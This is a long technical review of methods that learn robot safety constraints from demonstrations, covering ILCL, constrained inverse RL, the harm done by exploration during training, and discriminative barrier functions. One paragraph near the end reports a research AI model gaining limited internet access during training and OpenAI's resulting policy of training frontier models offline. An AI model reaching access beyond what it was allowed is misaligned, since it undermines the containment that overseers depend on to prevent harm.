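*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas. Each formula combines simple comparisons, such as "the distance to the nearest red area is above θ", with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The algorithm keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters them. It scores each formula by the share of earlier policies' rollouts that the formula rejects, sets the score to zero if the formula rejects any demonstration, and penalises long formulas. It then trains a new policy under the best formula and repeats the process, much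 like the game in multi-task ICL.

The researchers tested the learned rules in newly generated environments, where they trained a new policy under each rule:

| Task | Demonstrations | What changed in the new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, with two different rules | 20 per rule | Number, size and position of the coloured areas, in a workspace 1.5 times larger |
| Wiping a surface | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
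| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, compared with at most 10° in training |

In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. On the first navigation rule, its rate was at most 32.5%, which the paper reports as 50.4% lower than that of the best competing method. In the new environments, ILCL again had the lowest rate on every task, although it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs with the peg. Every other method broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except one that had a modest violation rate on the wiping task but often got stuck at the start.

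These figures count a run as a violation if the robot breaks the rule for even one time step. They also combine two sources of error, since the learned rule may be wrong or the new policy may disobey it. To separate them, Cho and colleagues took one learned rule for each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it. The share of these runs that broke the true rule was 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation rules, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for the peg. Much of the 63.3% violation rate in the peg task therefore probably came from policies that disobeyed a fairly accurate rule.

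The first navigation rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until coming within 0.08 of green. ILCL learned a formula with nearly the same structure and thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

A real robot arm also used a learned rule to insert a peg into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°. The rule carried over from simulation, but the policy needed four hours of further training on the real robot for each hole.

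All the methods in the comparison received features related to the true rules, such as the distance to the nearest red area. This distance means the same thing wherever the red areas are, so part of the generalisation came from the designer's choice of features.

### Formal conditions for generalisation

The clearest formal conditions for generalisation concern learned rewards rather than learned constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes the constraints are known and examines when a learned reward remains correct after the dynamics or the constraint limits change. According to the paper, learning generalises if all the rewards that explain the demonstrations lead to the same optimal behaviour in every new setting considered.

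Some changes to a reward have no effect until the dynamics change. Suppose turning right at a junction takes a robot into a room, and we subtract 9 from the reward for that turn and add 10 to the reward for leaving the room on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later 10 counts as 9, so the changes cancel out. A second robot skids when it turns right and misses the room. It loses 9 and never gets the 10, so it may avoid a turn that was worth making.

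Such changes, called potential shaping, add η(s) − γE[η(s′)] to the reward, where η can be any function of the state and E averages over the possible next states s′. An active constraint adds further ambiguity, as in the earlier speed-limit example.

The main theorem covers experts who keep some randomness in their choices. A learned reward generalises to all small changes in the dynamics and to any constraint limits if and only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant added everywhere. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, one expert's behaviour determines it this precisely only in the trivial case of a single state.

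Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features can solve this. It is enough that

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The columns of Φ are the features. The columns of Ξ generate the potential-shaping changes and include the known safety costs. The equation means that no reward built from the features can match a change that leaves the expert's behaviour the same. To check whether the equation holds, the designer must know both the dynamics and the constraints.

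The paper tests this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted regions. A set of 20 features satisfied the condition, and a set of 36 did not. The paper also tests ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which ignored the constraints and had to explain the expert's detours through the reward. The table shows how far each policy fell short of the best possible value of the expert's objective.

| Method | Shortfall with the original constraints | Shortfall after removing the constraints |
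|---|---|---|
| Constraints known, 20 features | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Constraints known, 36 features | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Constraints ignored, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The last method came close to the expert in training but had the largest shortfall afterwards. This experiment changed only the constraints, and the algorithm was given the expert's exact behaviour rather than a limited number of recordings.

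### Combining constraints from several robots

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. The set of states each constraint forbids contains the failure set, so the intersection does too, but it leaves out states that are dangerous for only some of the robots.

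They have not tested this proposal, and the braking example shows one of its limits. The intersection of the two cars' tubes is just the new car's tube, x < v²/16, which is still larger than the wall. A third car that could brake at 80 m/s² would reduce the forbidden distance at 20 m/s from 25 m to 2.5 m. Closely approximating the failure set therefore requires at least one very agile robot, or several robots that are agile in different ways.

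Intersecting learned constraints, so that a state is forbidden only if every constraint forbids it, removes some errors and adds others. If one expert never visited a safe corner but another did, the intersection correctly allows it. But the intersection also allows a dangerous state if even one constraint fails to cover it. If ten learned constraints each fail to cover a different 2% of a wall, their intersection fails to cover 20% of it.

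Demonstrations under different dynamics can provably help a learned reward transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) considers two experts who pursue the same reward under different dynamics. Earlier work had shown that even slightly different dynamics can be enough if the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. With limited data, the dynamics must differ much more.

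Their counterexample has two states, and only the second gives a reward. In both training environments, the robot's actions have almost no effect on where it goes, so the experts' choices reveal almost nothing about what they want. Even the opposite of the true reward fits both experts' behaviour nearly perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, a robot optimising that opposite reward goes to the wrong state.

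The researchers measure the difference between two sets of dynamics as an angle θ and prove that the error after transfer is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)].

Here ε̂ limits how far each expert is from optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples the bound. The researchers note that the bound tends to be loose, so a useful guarantee needs a very small ε̂. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics.

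In their experiment, the experts moved on a grid with wind from different directions, and the learned reward transferred better when the wind was stronger. No comparable guarantee exists for intersecting learned constraints, and Yue and colleagues describe transferring constraints to new environments as largely unexplored.

### Features that do not depend on the dynamics

Qadri and colleagues instead suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, provided that the new robot can match the expert's behaviour on those features.

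In the braking example, suppose the algorithm receives the distance x but not the speed. If the expert sometimes drives slowly right up to the wall, the demonstrations include every positive value of x. ICL can then forbid only x ≤ 0, the wall itself. This constraint and each car's braking ability together determine where that car has to slow down.

Leaving speed out of the constraint does not help if the expert's dynamics also limit which positions it can reach. A car with a wide turning circle may never get into the corner of a room, so a constraint based on position could forbid that corner to every later robot. A constraint without speed also cannot express a danger that depends on speed, such as skidding on a bend. It would either allow the bend at any speed or forbid it altogether.

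## Why does learning from demonstrations need exploration, and what harm can it do?

Most of the constraint-learning methods described so far run a half-trained policy many times before they return a constraint. Behaviour cloning avoids this by learning only from the recordings, so the robot need not act until training is over. But once it does act, its mistakes take it to states the expert never visited.

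### Why copying is not enough

Suppose a robot copies the careful driver but turns slightly too far left at a corner. It is now closer to the wall than the driver ever was, so no recording shows what to do there. Its next action is a guess, which may take it even further from the recorded states.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

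J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a run. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer run offers more chances of a first mistake and also leaves more steps on which to suffer for it.

The table shows this for a copy that makes one mistake per thousand steps. The expert's penalty is 0, and each bad step adds 1.

| Steps per run | Expected bad steps if each mistake lasts one step | Expected bad steps if the robot never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
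|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

For the longest run, the bound equals the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing. The copy could make at most one mistake per million steps if the bound were to fall to one bad step. Robots that drift back to familiar states do much better than this worst case, but a careful expert's recordings may contain few examples of how to recover.

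Ross and Bagnell later proposed DAgger with Geoffrey Gordon. This algorithm can fill gaps in the recordings by running the copy, asking the expert what to do in the states the copy reached, and retraining the copy on the answers. If the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake, the performance gap between the copy and the expert then grows roughly in proportion to T. But the copy has to reach a state before the expert is asked about it, and some of those states may be collisions.

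IRL, ICL and adversarial imitation run the policy, compare its behaviour with the recorded demonstrations, and use the difference to correct a reward, a constraint or a discriminator. They do not need an expert to be available during training.

### The training loop

Yang and Sibai describe ICL as one optimisation inside another, with policy training as the inner part and corrections to the constraint as the outer part. IRL has the same structure. The version of ICRL by Anwar and colleagues works as follows:

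1. Start with a random constraint network and a random policy.
2. Train the policy to collect reward under the current constraint.
3. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
4. Adjust the constraint network so that it rates the expert's behaviour as more acceptable and the policy's as less so.
5. Go back to step 2.

The network gives each state and action a value ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. The value of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the values along it. Step 4 changes the network's parameters in the direction

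(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over rollouts),

where ∇ log ζ(τ) is the direction that raises log ζ(τ) fastest. Behaviour that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Behaviour that only the policy shows appears only in the second term, so the update lowers its value.

The loop can require many runs because step 2 is itself trial and error. With 50 outer rounds of 1,000 training episodes each, an algorithm runs 50,000 episodes. Anwar and colleagues save time by reusing old rollouts for several updates of the constraint. They weight each recorded step by the ratio of its new ζ to its old one, so a step whose ζ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 counts for a quarter as much. Once the constraint has changed too much for the old rollouts to be representative, the algorithm trains the policy again and collects new rollouts.

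### Why violations help the learner

Only the policy's rollouts give the loop examples of behaviour that the expert avoided. Violations are therefore useful training examples, because if the policy never enters a forbidden region, that region appears in neither average and step 4 has no direct evidence against it.

This makes the process circular. The policy needs an accurate constraint to stay safe, but the constraint becomes accurate by learning from the policy's violations. At the start, the constraint is close to random, so the robot has the least protection when its untrained policy is most likely to act unsafely.

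Suppose ten equally short routes cross a forbidden strip of floor, and the algorithm needs 20 rollouts along a route before it forbids that route. If it learns about each route separately, the robot crosses the strip 200 times before it takes the longer, safe way round. A network that generalises from one route to neighbouring routes would need fewer crossings.

Even a correct constraint would not make the early policy safe, because Anwar and colleagues enforce the constraint through a penalty whose weight rises only while the policy's average cost is above the limit.

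The violations need not cause harm, however, if they happen in a simulator. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can cross a river by either of two bridges. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower bridge and would destroy the robot on its first crossing, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, and the policy takes the lower bridge because it is quicker. By comparing the expert's route with the policy's, the algorithm infers that the lower bridge is forbidden.

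### Measuring harm during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that aim for a safe policy at the end of training from those that also aim for safe exploration during training. Telling them apart requires different measures. Let vₜ be 1 if training step t breaks the true constraint and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of training steps.

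- The total number of violations is Σ vₜ.
- The cost rate is Σ vₜ / N, the share of training steps that break the constraint.
- The final violation rate is the share of test runs, after training, that contain at least one violation.

Two invented training runs each last a million steps. In run A, the violation rate falls linearly from 20% to zero. In run B, it stays at 1%. Each test run lasts 100 steps, and violations in run B are independent.

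| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Total violations | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost rate | 10% | 1% |
| Final violation rate | 0% | 63% |

Run A ends with a perfectly safe policy, but only after breaking the constraint ten times as often as run B. A is clearly better if the training took place in an isolated simulator, but on a real robot the 100,000 violations might have destroyed the hardware long before the policy became safe.

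None of these measures records how serious a violation was, since a light touch and a crash each count as 1. Totals also depend on what happens after a violation. A robot that enters a forbidden region adds 50 to the total if it stays for 50 steps, but only 1 if the simulator resets it at once.

### What experiments have measured

The ICRL benchmark of 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it possible to compare algorithms on the same tasks. It plots violation rates during training, but its tables cover only the finished policies. Its second measure, feasible reward, is the reward a policy collects before its first violation. Neither measure gives the total number of violations committed during training.

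Five of the tasks use simulated robots that must not move too far in one direction. The other two use a simulated car among vehicles whose movements come from recordings of German motorways. The car must stay below 40 m/s in one task and at least 20 m from other vehicles in the second. The table shows the lowest and highest final violation rates among the four algorithms tested.

| Task | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
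|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 0 | 47 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0 | 2 |
| Biased pendulum | 39 | 100 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0 | 19 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 88 |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14 | 33 |
| Motorway, minimum distance | 19 | 41 |

The pendulum task shows why some constraints are hard to learn. A cart balances a pole and earns 0.1 per step on the right-hand side of the track, rising to 1 at −0.01 and further left. Positions left of −0.015 are forbidden. The best safe policy must therefore balance the pole within a strip only 0.005 wide, and a small error in the learned boundary lets the cart earn the full reward in forbidden positions.

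These rates are not typical of ordinary tasks, because the researchers adjusted rewards and chose limits so that an agent trained without the constraint would tend to break it. They rejected a speed limit of 35 m/s because the car started above it in many scenarios and would have violated it whatever the policy did.

An algorithm with a low violation rate can also fail in other ways. The algorithm with the fewest violations on the motorway, which was based on adversarial imitation, drove off the road far more often than the others. With the Walker, it had no violations but earned less than a quarter of the best algorithm's feasible reward.

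The researchers trained the benchmark's experts by reinforcement learning, using the true constraint and a penalty for breaking it. They then ran the trained experts and, for the standard data set, kept only trajectories without a violation. Demonstrations can therefore be free of violations even when the expert broke the constraint during training.

Some later papers report violations during training more directly, although several study reinforcement learning without demonstrations. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) plots the frequency and number of violations over training for its own imitation method, ICRL and an unconstrained algorithm.

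A tutoring task in *MC-CPO* (2026) gives the clearest example of the difference between safe training and safe results. The tutor could earn engagement through an action that broke the teaching constraints. When training did not enforce the constraints, it converged on that action almost every time, with a return of 0.999 and violations in nearly every episode. A filter that blocked violations only during evaluation left this training behaviour unchanged. The paper's constrained method brought the violation rate close to zero after an initial period, with a return of 0.600.

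*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the early danger more directly. Its algorithm learns a model of which actions are allowed in each state and blocks the rest. Violations were more frequent at first because, according to the paper, the model was still untrained. They then fell quickly to near zero. Throughout training, including this early period, the algorithm had a lower violation rate than two standard algorithms, one of which used a penalty like the one in ICRL.

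Violations can remain common when they increase reward. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured violations of three constraints on a walking robot. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot broke the tilt limit on 43% of steps and the hip-speed limit on 53%. Among the paper's other methods, the lowest rates were 13% for tilt and 26% for hip speed. These are averages over all steps, so they do not show whether the rates were falling. Violations of the third constraint, a limit on overall speed, were rare, but they correlated with reward under every method for which the paper gives a correlation (0.33 to 0.81). A faster robot earned more reward, so training pushed it towards the limit.

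These experiments use different tasks, and some count violations by step and others by episode, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods. They do show that a method's final violation rate is a poor predictor of its violations during training.

### Is efficient exploration also safe?

One way to reduce the harm is to learn the constraint from fewer rollouts. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues study how a learner can do this when it does not know the dynamics. Many earlier algorithms assumed known dynamics or a model they could query for any state and action. Without either, the learner has to visit a state to find out what its actions do there.

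The paper measures success by how accurately the learner estimates the set of constraints that could explain the expert's behaviour. This estimate depends on each action's advantage A(s, a), which is how much more total reward the robot would get by taking action a in state s and then following the expert than by following the expert from the start. A refused shortcut is an action with a positive advantage that the expert never takes.

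For hard constraints, the paper's bound on the error in the estimated cost ĉ simplifies to

|c − ĉ| ≤ w |A − Â|,

where  is the estimated advantage and w is a scale factor. Errors in the advantage come from a wrong model of the dynamics or of the expert's behaviour. With γ = 0.9, an error in predicting the value of the next state can become up to 18 times as large in the advantage. The limit on w is also high if some actions are only slightly better or worse than the expert's, so such cases can require much more accurate estimates.

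Suppose a corridor is passable but closed for cleaning, and going through it would save two moves. If the robot doesn't know where the corridor leads, it can't tell whether the expert avoided a shortcut or had none to take. Once it knows, it can calculate that going through has a positive advantage and infer from the expert's avoidance that the corridor is forbidden. The most direct way to learn where the corridor leads is to drive through it while it is closed.

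Yue and colleagues propose two exploration strategies. The first, BEAR, sends the robot where new data should most reduce the upper bound on the estimation error. The second, PCSE, also aims to reduce the error, but explores only with policies from a restricted set guaranteed to contain the optimal one. This avoids collecting samples of behaviour irrelevant to the task. In the experiments, PCSE clearly outperformed the other exploration strategies.

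Both guarantees limit the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate, but they don't directly limit the number of violations. If two strategies break the constraint on the same share of steps, the one that needs fewer steps is safer. But the share may rise when exploration concentrates on informative states. For example, a strategy that breaks the constraint on 5% of 10,000 samples causes 500 violations, while one that breaks it on 40% of only 2,000 samples causes 800.

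There is reason to expect such concentration, because the trajectories that reveal forbidden actions are those that earn more reward than the expert's, and these must break the constraint somewhere. Restricting the candidate policies, as PCSE does, may keep the robot out of some dangerous places, but requiring the set to contain the optimal policy does not keep unsafe policies out of it.

Efficiency and safety conflict less when the learner can get the same information without exploring. A map could show where the closed corridor leads, so the robot could compare routes without moving.

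### When exploration reaches the real world

Violations can do real harm when the rollouts can affect people or property. In an isolated simulator, they waste only computing time, and avoiding them may even deprive the learner of useful examples. Almost all the experiments described here were run in simulation, so their results are violation counts rather than evidence of actual damage.

Exploration is most clearly harmful when a robot trains on real hardware. If the robot in run A takes ten steps per second, its million steps last about 28 hours, and it spends nearly three of those hours in violation. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* describes such exploration as often costly or unsafe in safety-critical settings. Starting in simulation reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the policy may still need practice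 on the real machine. Trial and error may do little damage with a small robot arm, but it could kill someone with a car.

Learning that continues after release raises the same issue on a larger scale. A robot with a fixed policy can still make mistakes, but it does not try new actions to learn from them. Suppose that 500 delivery robots are still learning and each takes 10,000 actions a day. If 1% of these actions are exploratory, and 1% of the exploratory actions break a safety rule, the fleet commits 500 violations a day, an average of one per robot. People nearby bear the risk and may not know that the robots are still learning.

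In the tutoring example, a filter added at evaluation would not have protected real students whose lessons were used as training data. A company that retrains a system after release has to check the training process as well as the updated policy, because tests of the policy cannot detect harm done during training.

A simulator is safe only if it is separate from the real world. An algorithm learning to manage a warehouse might practise on simulated shelves, but if someone forgot to disconnect it from the live purchasing system, each experimental order would buy real goods.

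Developers of AI agents also depend on this separation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out a policy of training its most advanced models without live internet access, because the company cannot yet rely fully on their alignment to prevent harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, describes an incident on 20 September in which a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

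## Can a learned barrier recognise obstacles absent from the demonstrations?

An ordinary discriminator has no separate measure of harm. Vishwakarma and colleagues try to add one by giving the discriminator the form of a barrier function. They call the result a discriminative barrier function (DBF) and report that it recognises obstacles absent from the demonstrations and makes learning itself safer.

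The robots avoided new obstacles, both in a simulated maze and on a small real car. But the learner had already run into other obstacles in simulation, and one of the discriminator's inputs indicated whether the robot was on top of one. The tests therefore show that the method can learn to avoid an obstacle in a new place when the input marks it, but not that it can recognise a new kind of danger.

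### A discriminator in the form of a barrier

When recordings contain states but no actions, an ordinary discriminator can be any function of a state s and the next state s′. In a DBF, it must have the form

D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

where h is a neural network. This is the barrier condition with every term on one side, so a move meets the condition exactly when D is at least zero. With α(h) = 0.5h, for example:

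| Move | h before | h after | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to the edge of the safe set | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fast approach to the edge | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Staying in an unsafe state | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Returning to the edge | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The policy trains on a reward calculated from D, so it receives less reward for a fast approach than for a slow one. Unlike a safety filter, the method never blocks a move.

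The labels are based on the assumptions that the expert's data are safe and the learner's are unsafe. The second assumption is often false, because a learner that crosses open floor without incident gets the same label as one that hits a wall. The method can still work because harmless states tend to appear in both datasets, while collisions appear only in the learner's.

The training objective has three parts:

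- The Wasserstein term is the average of D over the expert's moves minus its average over the learner's. Training makes this gap as large as possible.
- The gradient penalty discourages D from changing too quickly or too slowly between the two sets of data.
- The sign terms raise h at the expert's states and lower it at the learner's.

The sign terms are necessary because the Wasserstein term cannot determine where h crosses zero. If α is linear, adding 1 to h everywhere raises both averages of D by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. The sign terms add

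E_expert[(δ + h)₊] + E_learner[(δ − h)₊]

to the quantity that training maximises. Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small margin. While h is within δ of zero, these terms raise it at states that are more frequent in the expert's data and lower it at states that are more frequent in the learner's. If a state is equally frequent in both, they have no net effect.

If h is above δ at a wall that the learner hits, the formula's second term is zero and does not lower h, so only the Wasserstein term can correct the mistake. A standard hinge loss would keep lowering h until it was below −δ.

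*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced the gradient penalty for networks that generate images. Without a limit on its slope, a discriminator D could widen the Wasserstein gap indefinitely by scaling up its output. The penalty is (‖∇D‖ − 1)², where ‖∇D‖ is the steepness of D. The algorithm calculates it at random points on straight lines between expert and learner samples.

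Vishwakarma and colleagues connect this penalty to the epsilon-net argument that Robey and colleagues used, in which a slowly changing h extends safety from each expert state to its neighbours. That argument needs an upper bound on the slope of h, which the penalty does not provide. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, point out that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves large parts of the space unchecked. The DBF objective also does not require the expert's moves to meet the barrier condition, only to score higher on average than the learner's. The learned h therefore has no certificate, and the evidence for it is experimental.

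### Where the objective comes from

The derivation starts from the theory behind GAIL. Suppose an algorithm infers a cost from demonstrations, with a penalty ψ(c) on each candidate cost c, and then trains the best policy for that cost. The theory shows that the result is the policy π that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E record how often the policy and the expert make each move, and H(π) measures the randomness of the policy. The function ψ* is defined by

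ψ*(u) = max over c of [⟨u, c⟩ − ψ(c)],

where ⟨u, c⟩ multiplies u by c for each move and adds up the results.

Vishwakarma and colleagues set ψ to zero for costs of the barrier form and to infinity for all others. The maximum then considers only barrier-form costs, and ψ* becomes the largest gap in average cost that any of them can create between the policy and the expert. This gives a game in which h tries to widen the gap and the policy tries to close it. The cost has to be −D, because safer moves should cost less. (The paper's appendix uses D, but its algorithm has the correct sign.)

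The proof assumes that the set of allowed costs is closed and convex, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold for a neural network. It also assumes that states are already divided into safe and unsafe. The two labelling assumptions supply that division afterwards, so the proof does not show that h will be negative where the robot would be harmed.

The same form can also describe progress towards a goal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, whose discriminator contains the expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). This equals D when γ = 1 and g(s) = α(h(s)). But Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, AIRL's h matches the optimal value function up to a constant, so it measures how much reward the robot can still expect from a state.

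In a DBF, h has to guide the robot to the goal as well as keep it away from danger. If we add up D over a run, the differences h(s′) − h(s) reduce to the last value of h minus the first, which leaves mainly the sum of α(h(s)). A policy rewarded with D therefore gets the most reward by staying where h is high, and training makes h high where the expert spent its time.

The paper's first experiment shows this effect. A simulated car drove to a goal on open floor, where the expert circled. With a DBF, the h = 0 boundary closely followed the expert's route, including the circles, whereas with ordinary rewards it was too wide near the goal. This was a good result for imitation, but the floor had no hazards. Any state missing from the expert's data counted as unsafe, so a safety filter based on this h would have kept the car away from harmless floor.

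### The maze test

The main simulation compared three algorithms, each with and without a DBF. Two of them, GAIL and AIRL, train a policy network. The third, model predictive adversarial imitation learning (MPAIL), uses a planner instead (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*). At each step in the maze, MPAIL sampled 512 action sequences, used a model of the vehicle to predict where each would lead over 11 steps, and scored the predictions with the learned reward. It then chose an action based mainly on the best-scoring sequences.

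The researchers trained the expert policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for approaching the goal and penalising it for collisions. They trained it in many wall layouts, and the imitators received only the states it visited. Producing these demonstrations therefore took trial and error with a known safety rule, but the method is meant for situations where the designer doesn't have such a rule.

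The imitators trained among the moving horizontal walls described earlier, and the test added the vertical wall. The table shows each method's average and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Method | Robots that collided (%) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5 ± 25.4 | −0.030 ± 0.174 |
| GAIL with DBF | 0 | 0.300 ± 0.014 |
| MPAIL | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 0.455 ± 0.029 |
| MPAIL with DBF | 0 | 0.338 ± 0.022 |
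| AIRL | 0 | 0.246 ± 0.041 |
| AIRL with DBF | 0 | 0.264 ± 0.078 |

The improvement is clearest for MPAIL, which collided at a similar rate in all five runs without a DBF and had no collisions when a DBF was added. The DBF also reduced MPAIL's reward by about a quarter, and plain MPAIL had the highest reward of any method despite its collisions. GAIL's collision rate varied so much between runs that its average is a poor guide to the rate in a new run.

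Plain AIRL had no collisions either, so a robot did not need a DBF to avoid the new wall. The researchers attribute this to AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is now the probability that a move is the expert's. But MPAIL collided 12.3% of the time, and according to the paper it uses the same reward, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation. It may work better with a trained policy than with a planner.

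AIRL's result may also depend on the type of expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents, like those in the maze, while the reward −ln(1 − D) worked better with human demonstrations.

GAIL's reward in these tests was ln D, which is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that such a reward can lead an agent to end its run as early as possible, even by failing. If D = 0.5 at every step, a full run of 100 steps earns a total reward of about −69, while one that crashes after 10 steps earns about −7. If collisions ended runs in the maze, this bias could have contributed to GAIL's crashes. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because GAIL with a DBF also used ln D and never collided.

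### What else changed along with the barrier

The versions with a DBF differed from the plain ones in several other ways. They used a Wasserstein loss instead of ordinary classification, a different activation function and a higher learning rate for the discriminator. They also used the gradient penalty in place of spectral normalisation, another way to limit a network's slope.

The versions with a DBF also trained the discriminator on a replay buffer, a store of past moves, which held 200,000 moves in the MPAIL version. Plain MPAIL trained its discriminator only on recent rollouts. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a replay buffer as a mixture of all the policies from training. The buffer could matter a great deal for safety because it keeps early crashes in the training data. Once a policy has learned to avoid walls, its recent rollouts contain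 few collisions, and a discriminator trained only on them may stop scoring walls as bad.

Reusing old data can also reduce the number of rollouts a learner needs. Kostrikov and colleagues report that their algorithm, which combined a replay buffer with a more efficient form of reinforcement learning, cut the number of interactions by a factor of 10 on average. To isolate the effect of the barrier form, the researchers would have to change only the formula for D and keep the loss, network settings and replay buffer the same.

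### What was new about the wall?

The maze discriminator's only inputs were the coordinates and the occupancy of the cell beneath the robot (0 for free, 1 for occupied). The table compares four situations, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Situation | Occupancy | In the demonstrations? | In the learner's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free floor | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Horizontal wall | 1 | No | Yes |
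| New vertical wall | 1 | No | No, but horizontal walls give the same occupancy |
| Oil on the floor, not on the map | 0 | No | No, and free floor gives the same occupancy |

Coordinates alone predicted danger poorly in training because the walls moved, and some of the expert's routes ran through places where a wall stood in another layout. Occupancy predicted danger much better. It was 1 when the learner was on a wall, and it was never 1 in the demonstrations if the expert never collided. Training could therefore most easily separate the learner's data from the demonstrations by lowering h wherever occupancy was 1.

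The same rule applies to the vertical wall because the discriminator has no input for a wall's direction or shape. A new wall changes the occupancy value at certain coordinates, and h falls there. The gradient penalty allows this drop. If h changes by at most 1 per unit of input, a cell where h is 0.3 when free can have an h as low as −0.7 when occupied.

GAIL and MPAIL also had access to occupancy, but neither learned to avoid the new wall reliably on its own. Adding a DBF enabled both to avoid it reliably, although nobody had labelled any state as a collision.

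The robot would drive into the oil, however, because the oil's cells have the same inputs as free floor. The method could also reject something harmless. If the map marked a curtain as occupied, the robot would treat it as a wall.

A barrier function should fall as the robot approaches danger, but these inputs also prevent h from falling as the robot nears a new wall. At 10 cm from the vertical wall, the occupancy is still 0 and h has the value it would have on open floor. It drops only when the robot is on an occupied cell, unless the map shows obstacles as larger than they are.

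Any anticipation has to come from other parts of the system. The policy networks received a map of the surrounding 4.1 m × 4.1 m, and the planner could evaluate h at positions it had not yet reached. If one of the planner's 512 action sequences ran into the wall, the predicted position had an occupancy of 1 and the sequence scored badly.

Speed was not an input to h either. As in the earlier example of braking before a wall, a function of position alone gives the same value whether or not the robot is moving slowly enough to stop. This matters little for a small car with a top speed of 1 m/s, but it would matter at road speeds.

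A test of recognition would have to include a hazard that the inputs can reveal but do not explicitly label. For example, the discriminator could train on camera images in which walls are the only obstacles, then be tested on images of a staircase. In the maze, a simple rule against entering occupied cells would be a useful comparison. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that a designer can combine a known barrier with a learned one by taking the smaller of their values. If the occupancy rule were built in this way, the robot would not have to hit walls to learn it.

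### Twenty trials on a small car

The hardware test used a one-tenth-scale race car in a room with a motion-capture system. The researchers recorded a few real trajectories as demonstrations, trained the methods in simulation with obstacles in random positions, then ran them on the car without further training. Each method had five trials in each of four obstacle layouts.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average closest distance to an obstacle (m) |
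|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.04 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.34 |
| GAIL with DBF | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.50 |
| MPAIL with DBF | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.19 |

The absence of collisions is most informative for MPAIL with a DBF, which usually got past the obstacles and reached the goal. GAIL with a DBF kept much further from obstacles but reached the goal only once. The researchers blame the low success rate on differences between the simulator and the real car, and on the policy's lack of planning.

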